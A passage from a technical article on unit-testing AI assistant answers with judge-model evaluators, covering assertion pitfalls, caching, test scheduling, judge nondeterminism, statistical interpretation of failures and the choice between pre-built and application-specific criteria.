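The remedy is to assert that a valid score exists and is high enough, and to check the diagnostics first so that the cause appears in the test output:

```csharp
Assert.IsFalse(
    result.ContainsDiagnostics(d => d.Severity >= EvaluationDiagnosticSeverity.Warning),
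    "An evaluator reported a warning or an error.");
Assert.IsTrue(groundedness.Value is >= 4.0 and <= 5.0);
```

Microsoft's engineers use the first of these assertions in the library's own tests. In *QualityEvaluatorTests.cs*, the assertion also prints the text of each diagnostic, so the developer doesn't have to look it up in the report.

The table compares the three ways of asserting. Every "Passes" entry is a false result because the test has no valid score to check.

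| What happened | `Interpretation!.Failed` is false | `Interpretation?.Failed` isn't true | Score is from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No readable score | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Score above 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Context missing | Fails with an exception | Passes | Fails |

DeepEval has similar traps, but the developer has to switch them on. DeepEval's *Flags and Configs* describes two flags: `-s` skips any metric whose inputs are missing, and `-i` ignores errors while a metric runs. Both are useful when one malformed reply would otherwise stop a long run. But if the retrieval context is missing from every test case, `-s` skips the faithfulness metric everywhere and leaves no result. Anyone who uses these flags should also check how many scores the run produced, because a suite of 200 questions that produces only 140 faithfulness scores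 has a problem even if all 140 are perfect.

A test that has never failed is somewhat suspect for the same reason. The quickest check is to replace the assistant's reply with answer B for one run and see whether the test fails, then do the same without the context.

### What caching saves and what it hides

With `enableResponseCaching` on, the .NET library stores each model reply and returns it if a later run sends the same prompt to the same model. Stored replies expire after 14 days by default. The samples in Microsoft's *Evaluation examples* don't use the reporting package, which contains the cache, so they call the judge on every run.

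Any change to the judge's prompt triggers a new call. If the shop changes the deadline in its policy text, the groundedness evaluator has to call the judge again. The relevance evaluator doesn't receive the policy, so it can use the stored reply if the answer is the same. A library update that rewords the rubric would trigger new calls for every answer.

The cache saves more model calls if the assistant's calls also go through it. In Microsoft's planet sample they do, so a second run contacts no model. In the return-policy test above, the assistant uses its own connection and writes a fresh answer each time. If that answer differs from the last one by even a word, the judge's prompt changes too, and the library calls the judge again.

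DeepEval caches test results, not the assistant's replies. It reuses a score only if the developer passes the `-c` flag and both the test case and the metric's settings are unchanged. The assistant still has to answer, so a change in its behaviour remains visible.

A fully cached rerun replays earlier results, so it doesn't measure variation. Ten passing runs in a row might be one run and nine replays. To see whether the result holds up, a developer has to turn the cache off or repeat each test case with DeepEval's `-r` flag, leaving out `-c`.

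The cache can also hide a change in the model itself. Hasan and colleagues give the invented example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when a user remarks that it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the underlying model, it responds to the same remark by asking whether the user would like the lamp on. A cached test would replay the old behaviour until the entry expired, because neither the prompt nor the model's name has changed. An unreadable reply from the judge would presumably be cached too, and the test would remain inconclusive until that entry expired.

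Many teams use a continuous integration (CI) server, which runs the tests automatically whenever someone submits a change. If each run starts on a clean machine, a cache on the local disk is empty every time. Microsoft offers a package that keeps the replies and results in Azure storage, where later runs and other team members can reach them.

### Every commit or every night

Suppose the shop has 200 test questions and uses the two evaluators from the .NET test. One uncached run needs 200 calls to the assistant and 400 to the judge. If the team commits 20 changes a day, testing each one takes 12,000 calls a day, compared with 600 for one nightly run. Claim-based metrics such as DeepEval's faithfulness need more, because they call the judge several times per answer.

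The wait may matter more than the money. Yu and colleagues' groundedness evaluator cost about one cent per answer with a small judge model. At that price, 200 answers cost about $2 per run, or $40 for 20 runs. But if each of the 600 calls takes two seconds, a run takes 20 minutes with one call at a time. Running 20 calls at once cuts this to about a minute, if the model provider's rate limits allow it.

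AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers of AI agents to run the full suite on every commit and to block deployment if anything fails. This is sound advice for tests that fail only when the code is broken, but evaluator tests can also fail because the assistant phrased something differently or because the judge scored a borderline answer a point lower. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails for no clear reason. According to pytest's *Flaky tests*, developers who can't rely on a failure may stop trusting the results and miss real faults.

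DeepEval's answer is to let the developer mark a metric as flaky:

```python
FaithfulnessMetric(threshold=0.9, flaky=True)
```

The run still reports the metric's score and verdict and counts its failures separately, but those failures can't make the test case fail. A related option, `threshold=None`, records the score without a verdict. Both options are reasonable for a noisy fluency score that the team wants to watch over time, but risky for groundedness. If the faithfulness metric in the return-policy test is marked flaky, no evaluator can fail that test, and an assistant that promises free postage can go live with the problem recorded only in a report that the team may not read.

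A mixed schedule avoids most of this. On every commit, the team can run its ordinary tests, plus evaluator tests for a few dozen important questions, with the cache on. Every night, it can run the whole suite with the cache off, which would also reveal an unannounced model update. The nightly run needn't block anything, but someone has to read the results.

Some of the per-commit tests need no judge. The assertion `assert "30 days" in answer` is free to run, catches B, and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it would also fail an answer that says "thirty days", and it doesn't catch C, so it can't replace the groundedness test.

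### How many projects use evaluators in their tests

Few projects ran evaluators inside unit-test frameworks in 2025. Hasan and colleagues collected test functions from open-source Python projects on GitHub, 15,964 from 39 frameworks for building agents and 110,891 from 439 applications built with such frameworks. They read a random sample from each group and recorded which testing techniques each sampled function used.

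| Technique | Frameworks (377 functions) | Applications (382 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assertions | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Checking that the output contains something | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Setting the temperature or similar options | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The 1.1% corresponds to about four functions, so the true share could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.7%. One of the four may show why the share is low. It uses a judge model with a threshold of 0.7 to check that an assistant for job applicants names the right company and no other. An ordinary assertion could have checked that the right company was named.

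These figures describe test functions, not the share of projects that use an evaluator. Ten of the 439 applications account for about 70% of the functions, and the researchers sampled in proportion to size, so a small project with a handful of DeepEval tests would have had little chance of appearing. The study covered only Python functions, so it couldn't have found promptfoo's configuration files or any .NET tests. It began in June 2025, so current use may well be higher. DeepEval's documentation now mentions more than 20 million evaluations a day, but this includes evaluations outside unit tests, and a few large users could account for most of that total.

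Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers may not know about these tools, or may find them hard to learn or a poor fit with existing test frameworks. They didn't ask the developers, so these are guesses. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that most tests in an agent project cover ordinary code, such as tools and file handling, where an exact assertion is the better choice. Only about 5% of the sampled functions tested the model directly.

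About 1% tested prompts, which is harder to excuse because a small change to a prompt can change every answer. More recent work suggests that testing is still thin where model output is involved. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely cover hostile inputs or failures that unfold over several steps.

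The code around the model needs tests too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the code in ten popular agent systems that processes a model's output, for example by parsing a reply or choosing which tool to run. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code, from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. The tests caught about a third of the small faults that the researchers automatically inserted into it.

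An evaluator is a clumsy way to find faults in the code that handles a model's replies. If a bug drops the last sentence of every answer before the customer sees it, a relevance or completeness score may fall slightly, and the developer then has to work out why. A conventional test can give the code a fixed reply in place of the model's and assert that all of it comes through. It needs no judge or threshold and has no cost per run.

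## How much a pass or a failure proves

A test oracle is whatever decides whether the output of a test is correct. In `assert add(2, 2) == 4`, the oracle is the comparison with 4. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and define two properties of oracles. A sound oracle accepts only correct output, and a complete oracle accepts all correct output. The comparison with 4 has both properties, at least for the returned value.

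An evaluator with a threshold is also an oracle, but it can usually make both kinds of error. It can give a false pass to answer C, which invents free postage, or raise a false alarm by failing answer A. Software testers had fallible oracles long before language models. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours. It defines an oracle only as a tool that "helps you decide" whether a program passed.

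Evaluators make mistakes often enough to matter, and they can make different mistakes from one run to the next. A pass or a failure is therefore evidence rather than proof, and its strength depends on the evaluator's error rates and on how common bad answers are.

### Why the same test gives different results

The assistant may write a different answer each time. If it gives C in 10% of runs and A in the rest, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.953).

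The judge may also give the same answer different scores on different runs, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to the way servers batch requests. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round numbers, that order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In the judge, the differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

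Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

That difference in wording wouldn't matter to a test unless it changed the score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly choose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, and measured the flip rate, which is the share of trials that differ from the majority verdict.

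| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Most evaluators are probably steadier than this. Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, and both judge models are old. The trials also varied the order of the two responses, so a preference for the first one could explain some of the flips. But borderline answers also occur in real tests. Under Microsoft's rubric, C could score anywhere from 3 to 5, and the pass mark is 4.

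Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, studied a task closer to groundedness. Three open models judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources, three times each with random sampling on. Each model's self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. Newer models may well do better, but 0.33 is low for repeated judgments by the same model.

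A team that runs the judge on its own hardware can remove most of this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab used calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar method. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number of graphics chips also affects reproducibility, and that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones largely solves the problem.

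None of this makes the judge more accurate. A judge can give C a 5 every time even if that score is wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which tested two small local judges, reports that a judge can give very stable scores and still agree little with people.

### When the provider replaces the judge

The model behind a hosted judge can also be replaced without any change to the user's code. Microsoft tuned its groundedness prompt for GPT-4o, but its retirement schedule listed 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for that model's May 2024 version and GPT-5.1 as its replacement. An earlier notice, reproduced in Microsoft's *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, gave the date as 31 March. Under that notice, standard deployments with automatic upgrades would move to GPT-5.1 in the weeks before retirement.

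Suppose the old judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers and the new one 5%. On 100 good answers, average failures rise from two to five, and the team may spend days looking for a fault in an assistant that hasn't changed.

Pinning the judge to an exact version delays this problem. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains that a pinned deployment keeps its version only until that version retires. OpenAI likewise stops accepting standard requests for a model after its shutdown date. Some model names are not tied to one version. OpenAI pointed the name `chat-latest` at a new model on 7 October 2026, so any test using that name for its judge switched to a different judge that day.

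The team should therefore compare the two judges while both are still available. It can have both score the same few thousand saved answers from the assistant. Because the answers are fixed, any difference in scores beyond the judges' normal run-to-run variation comes from the replacement. People can then read the answers the judges scored differently, along with a sample of the others, to find out which judge is better.

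### What a failed test means

Suppose the shop has 100 test questions, the assistant answers all of them well, and the evaluator wrongly fails 2% of good answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that every test passes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one test fails in about 87% of runs. A team that blocks a release after any failure would block most releases even though every answer was good. To get a false failure in only 5% of runs, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%, far below the rates in the studies of groundedness judges.

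The team could block a release only when five or more tests fail. With 100 good answers and a 2% false alarm rate, five or more fail by chance in about 5% of runs. If 5% of the answers then go bad and the evaluator catches 80% of those, the rule blocks the release about 71% of the time. But it would allow a release when only the return-policy question fails, so the most important questions need their own rule.

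The meaning of a single failure depends on how many answers are bad to begin with. Suppose 5% are bad, and the evaluator catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

- 50 are bad, and the evaluator fails 40 of them;
- 950 are good, and the evaluator fails 47.5 of them on average.

Of the 87.5 failures, 40 are real, or about 46%. In general:

share of failures that are real = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × a]

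Here b is the share of bad answers, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. In the table, d is fixed at 80% and a at 5%.

| Bad answers | Answers that fail | Failures that are real | Passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 5% |

As the assistant improves, a larger share of the failures are false alarms, although the evaluator is no worse.

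A failure is still a good reason to read the answer. In the middle row, about 40 of the roughly 88 failed answers are bad, compared with four or five in 88 answers chosen at random.

A pass in the middle row lowers the chance that an answer is bad from 5% to 1.1%, but only if the evaluator catches 80% of the kind of error the assistant makes. If all the bad answers contain invented benefits like free postage, and the evaluator's rule allows such benefits, it catches none of them. Bad answers then make up 5.2% of the passes, slightly more than before the test, because the evaluator has removed only good answers.

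### Correcting the failure rate

In the middle row, 8.75% of the answers fail but only 5% are bad. A developer who knows the evaluator's error rates can calculate the share of bad answers from the share that fail. The calculation uses sensitivity and specificity, two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of good answers that the evaluator passes (1 minus the false alarm rate).

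true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 0.05

The formula dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), but write it for the share of correct answers instead of bad ones. They also show that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates used here, the uncorrected rate of bad answers is too high if fewer than 20% of answers are bad and too low if more are.

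With small samples, the correction can give impossible results. If only four of 100 answers fail, it gives (0.04 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or −1.3%. The developer can treat this as 0, but the negative result mainly shows that 100 answers are too few for this evaluator.

The error rates are estimates too. The developer gets them by having people label some answers and comparing the labels with the evaluator's verdicts, a step that Lee and colleagues call calibration. The simple form of their uncertainty formula, rewritten for bad answers, is:

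standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − b)² × sp(1 − sp)/g + b² × se(1 − se)/h] ÷ (se + sp − 1)

Here f is the observed failure rate among n answers, b is the corrected rate, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, estimated from h bad and g good labelled answers. With 1,000 test answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error of b is 3.0 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of b, so the true rate could be from 0 to about 11%.

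Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling more good answers reduces it. With 180 good and 20 bad answers, the margin falls from 5.9 points to 4.8. Lee and colleagues provide a procedure for choosing the split.

But if people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the evaluator, the margin would be only 3.0 points. Using the evaluator adds 1,000 verdicts but makes the estimate less precise, because the human labels are used up on calibration. A better evaluator could reverse this. With a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 99% and 100 labels of each kind, the margin would be 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, and none beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

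A developer who wants to know how often an assistant is wrong may get a better estimate by reading 200 answers than by relying on an evaluator. Evaluators are more useful for finding answers worth reading and for noticing changes between human checks.

### One calibration for two versions

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to measure the evaluator's error rates once and reuse them for every new version of the assistant. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new version makes more or fewer mistakes, as long as the evaluator is still equally good at recognizing them.

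*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading a corrected failure rate can be when the evaluator's error rates change. Suppose the shop's new assistant gives bad answers 8% of the time instead of 5%, but writes so smoothly that the evaluator catches only 40% of them. If the evaluator also fails 5% of the good answers, the measured failure rate is 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 7.8%, which the old calibration corrects to 3.7%. The new version is worse but appears better, and the correction makes that result seem more trustworthy.

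The fall in detection is realistic, since Tan and colleagues saw a similar one when GPT-4.1 judged the answers of a better writer.

Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data. Two judges graded exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same calibration for both models put them in the wrong order in one comparison, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order. On mathematics questions, the judge's J differed less between the two models (0.52 and 0.40), and the estimates were better.

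The correction formula also divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies every error. A one-point error in the failure rate becomes 1.3 points after correction when J is 0.75, and 11 points when J is 0.09.

Another estimator, PPI++, copes better with weak judges in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the human labels and uses the evaluator only for an adjustment:

bad rate = rate people found in the labelled sample + λ × (failure rate on all answers − failure rate on the labelled sample)

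λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it shrinks towards 0 if the evaluator's verdicts correlate only weakly with the labels. Suppose people find that 5% of the labelled answers are bad, and the evaluator fails 9% of the labelled answers but 8.75% of all answers. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 5% + 0.5 × (8.75% − 9%) ≈ 4.9%. The method needs labels for each version's own answers, so the team still has to do the labelling that a shared calibration would avoid.

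### What a clean run rules out

If 100 independent test cases all pass, the true failure rate may still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the result can't rule out rates much lower than 3% with 95% confidence. When no case fails, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

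This limit applies to failures that the evaluator flags. If it catches 80% of bad answers and never raises a false alarm, the limit for bad answers is 3% ÷ 0.8, or about 3.7%. The test sets no limit on how common an error is if the evaluator never catches that kind of error.

The cases must also be independent. Asking ten questions ten times each gives 100 results but little evidence about an eleventh question. A hundred wordings of "What is the return policy?" have the same problem.

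A run with no failures can be suspicious. An evaluator that wrongly fails 5% of good answers should pass 100 good answers in a row only about 0.6% of the time. If it does so regularly, either the false alarm rate is lower than the developer thought or the test has stopped measuring anything.

### Repeats, averages and paired comparisons

Repeating the judge's call and taking a majority vote removes some of the random error. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 87% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes weren't enough. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, a vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They also report that switching off random sampling lowered accuracy, but within the normal variation between runs.

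Taking a majority vote over repeated calls helps only if the judge is right more than half the time about the answer in question. If the judge correctly fails C in 70% of calls, the majority of 11 calls fails C 92% of the time. If it wrongly passes C in 70% of calls, voting raises the error rate from 70% to 92%, and the developer pays for 11 calls instead of one.

Rerunning only the failed tests takes less computation. If a test counts as failed only when it fails twice, a random false alarm rate of 2% falls to 0.04%, and a suite of 100 good answers fails in 4% of runs instead of 87%. The detection rate also falls, from 80% to 64% if the misses are random. Rerunning doesn't help if the judge misjudges the same answer every time.

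Averages vary less than single results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 cases per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on metrics such as faithfulness. That is narrow enough to separate good models from poor ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. For the shop, an average over 200 questions would show a general decline but, as with fluency scores, would hardly change if one answer were broken.

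A comparison of two versions of an assistant is much more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 200 questions and the new one fails 10. If each version had its own random questions, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 5.1 points, so it could be due to chance. If both answered the same questions, the new version might pass 11 that the old one failed and fail one that the old one passed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

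If the judge's errors favour one version, using the same questions for both doesn't cancel them. The developer can read the 12 answers that changed, along with a few that passed both times, which takes less time than a new calibration.

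## General criteria or criteria written for the application

Even an evaluator that measures coherence perfectly won't help a shop whose AI assistant writes coherent answers with the wrong deadline. Some practitioners therefore advise developers to read the application's answers first and then write criteria for the mistakes they find, rather than measure quality with pre-built evaluators at all.

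In *AI Evals*, an FAQ from a course they teach to engineers and product managers, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise developers against using ready-made metrics. They write that such metrics "measure abstract qualities that may not matter for your use case" and that "Good scores on them don't mean your system works." An August 2025 version of the FAQ also quotes Eleanor Berger, a teaching assistant on the course, who warns that "in the worst case they create an illusion of confidence that is unjustified".

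The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The failures that matter most are specific to an application.
2. General criteria, such as relevance and coherence, don't cover those failures.
3. Developers take a good general score as evidence that the application works.
4. Pre-built evaluators therefore create false confidence.

Husain and Shankar support this with examples from their work, not measurements, and describe their advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". The one use they allow for general metrics is finding conversations worth reading. The shop could sort 1,000 conversations by groundedness score and read the lowest 50, which would be useful even if many scores were wrong.

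### The case for pre-built evaluators

The main advantage of pre-built evaluators is that they work before anyone has labelled data. In Husain and Shankar's alternative, the team first reads at least 30 conversations unaided and continues to about 100. Each failure that needs a judge model then requires 100 to 200 labelled examples, so four could require 400 to 800, minus any that the team can reuse. A pre-built groundedness evaluator needs only the answer and the policy. Microsoft also suggests combinations, such as retrieval, groundedness, relevance and content safety for a RAG application, so the developer doesn't have to decide what to measure first.

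This comparison is a little unfair to custom judges. The labels mostly measure how often a judge is wrong, and a pre-built evaluator needs the same check. A custom yes-or-no question can also run on the first day if the team is willing to trust it untested. The pre-built evaluator only saves the team the work of writing the prompt.

A second advantage is a common baseline. Microsoft argues that a score in a pre-release test means the same as a score in production because the evaluators are identical. This is useful within one application, as long as the judge model stays the same. But agreement between judges can be superficial. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) analysed 105,600 evaluations by three judges and found that the judges ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on individual answers (0.72). Sharing only the structure of a rubric restored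 62% of their total agreement, so a shared rubric can make scores more consistent without making them more accurate.

Pre-built evaluators also catch gross regressions. A relevance test would detect a broken search step, for example, even if nobody had foreseen that fault.

Finally, developers can customize pre-built evaluators. Microsoft's *Custom evaluators (preview)* describes how to add criteria in code or in a prompt. But a team that rewrites the groundedness prompt loses the baseline it shared with teams that use the original.

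### Testing the premises

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that important failures are specific. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, used questions from HealthBench, for which physicians had written criteria for each question. Judge models compared a physician's answer with a bad one, using five general criteria, 37 criteria shared among similar questions, or the question's own criteria. The question's own criteria gave the most accurate results. With coarser criteria, the judges often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties.

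The design favours specific criteria, however, because the researchers produced the bad answers by having a model follow criteria for unrelated questions. Those answers were likely to fail the criteria written for the actual question. In *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025), a paper on grading computer programs, question-specific criteria beat general ones on a harder set of algorithm problems, but both did well on an easier set. General criteria may be enough when good and bad answers are easy to tell apart.

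Fluency and coherence evaluators miss these failures, but groundedness evaluators miss only some of them. The wrong deadline in B and the free postage in C are specific to the shop, but both are also groundedness failures. Husain and Shankar describe a property assistant that suggests viewings that aren't available. A groundedness evaluator could catch this if it received the calendar as context.

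Another of their examples is harder for any general criterion to catch. A support agent follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human. Each answer may be relevant, fluent and fully grounded, but customers find the process frustrating, and only someone who reads the conversations notices this.

The claim about how developers read scores has the least evidence. Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, lists helpfulness, coherence and hallucination scores under "What most teams do", and notes for the podcast *Chain of Thought* report his view that dashboards of such scores create a false sense of security, but neither source offers a survey. Some vendors also warn against reading scores this way. Microsoft's *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents* states that a model-generated score "is not proof that the answer is correct". A developer who heeds this warning can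 run a general evaluator without being misled.

The conclusion therefore holds for developers who judge the whole application by a general score. The current FAQ similarly limits its claim to people who use the metrics "as quality measures".

### People change their criteria as they grade

The advice to read answers before writing criteria draws on an earlier study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Nine practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes tests for them and compares the results with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. They graded outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked to list up to three well-known people, companies or other entities mentioned in each of 100 tweets.

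The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted lists in which most items were proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs repeated hashtags while others dropped the symbol and wrote "Nike", and had to decide which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Five of the nine participants both added criteria and reinterpreted old ones, which the researchers call criteria drift.

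The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Its main finding is also evidence against fixing any criteria in advance, including those an application's own developers write. Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the criteria GPT-4 suggested, so a ready-made list was a useful place to start.

Tests written for an application can also be poor. In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues compared tests based on criteria they chose themselves with tests from a fully automatic system.

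| Application | Tests | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 4, human-chosen criteria | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | 9, automatic | 49% | 39% |
| Facts from medical calls | 3, human-chosen criteria | 33% | 10% |
| Facts from medical calls | 5, automatic | 33% | 10% |

Human choice helped with the product descriptions, but the tests still rejected 39% of the good ones. In the medical application, the tests missed two-thirds of the bad outputs. A team that wrote its own criteria but never checked the tests could have as much false confidence as a team that relied on a coherence score.

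More recent judges apply expert criteria fairly well. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini judged whether answers met each criterion and agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, close to the 0.59 between two experts.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that yes-or-no grading matched human grades about 20 percentage points better than a three-level scale did. Much of that gain may come from the measure used, macro F1, on which random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three. Yes-or-no questions are still a sensible choice for a unit test, which has to pass or fail anyway.

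### When a model writes the criteria

Writing criteria for every question takes time, so some suites now have a model do it. Google Cloud recommends "adaptive rubrics", in which a model reads each prompt and writes a set of pass-or-fail criteria for it. In its example, the prompt is a request for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article. The model's three criteria are that the response summarizes the article, has exactly four sentences and is optimistic. The sample response meets two of them and scores 66.7%. According to Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics*, even the default "general quality" metric works this way.

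For the shop, if the prompt includes the retrieved policy, the model can write a criterion that requires 30 days. With only the customer's question, it can write one that requires a deadline, but it has no source for the correct number of days.

Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* describes a similar feature that generates criteria from an assistant's instructions, reference files and past conversations. Microsoft recommends it as the "primary measure of agent quality", alongside built-in evaluators for groundedness and safety. With this recommendation, Microsoft concedes much of Husain and Shankar's argument.

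The way Microsoft combines the criteria can undo the benefit of making them specific. A judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and the published examples match this formula:

score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ (5 × sum of weights)

The sample rubric is for a restaurant's booking assistant. Its weights add up to 31, and enforcing the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5. If the assistant books a table for 12 when the maximum is 8, and the judge gives it 1 for enforcing the rules and 5 for everything else, the score is (26 × 5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 155, or 0.87, which passes the default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a low score on one criterion can cause a failure by itself only if the criterion carries more than 62.5% of the total weight. In Microsoft's example of this mistake, the booking fails because the judge also marks it down on every other criterion.

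Husain and Shankar suggest counting an answer as a pass only if it passes every check, which avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

Models can also generate the wrong criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judge models choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. They compared judging with no rubric, with a rubric the judges had generated, and with a rubric people had written from the instruction alone. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human choice.

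| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so judges should do better on ordinary answers. But the gap between generated and human criteria is large. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per question and 58.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. A developer may therefore gain a lot from writing just a few criteria.

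One of the failures resembles answer C. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required the assistant to ask for the rate. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

All seven judges that Zhang and colleagues compared did better on average with their own rubrics than with none, by 1.6 to 19 points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites this research and warns that generated rubrics may do more harm than using none, but these averages don't support that warning.

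Generated criteria seem better at detecting damage than at guiding improvement. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, took answers by GPT-5.6 Terra to 105 health questions and had the model edit them to pass or fail every generated criterion. They then measured the effect on criteria written by experts:

transfer = net number of expert criteria that changed ÷ number that could have changed

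If an answer meets six of ten expert criteria and the edited version meets seven, it has gained one of the four it was missing, so the transfer is 0.25. Editing answers to fail the generated criteria also lowered the expert scores substantially. Editing them to pass didn't raise the expert scores when Qwen3.8 27B had written the criteria, and raised them only slightly when Opus 5 had. This supports using generated criteria to catch regressions. But the edits were drastic because they targeted every criterion at once, so Skalnes and colleagues' main result doesn't show whether generated criteria would catch a single invented sentence about postage.

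*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people, so rewording alone isn't enough to fix weak criteria.

### A test set for the return policy

The shop can write its tests directly from the policy. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2025), Kuchin similarly turns a bank's FAQ on password resets into requirements for an answer. Microsoft (2026) describes ASSERT, an open-source tool that automatically converts an organization's written policies into test cases.

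The first test is an exact check of the deadline:

```python
import re

def states_deadline(answer):
    return set(re.findall(r"(\d+)[- ]days?", answer)) == {"30"}
```

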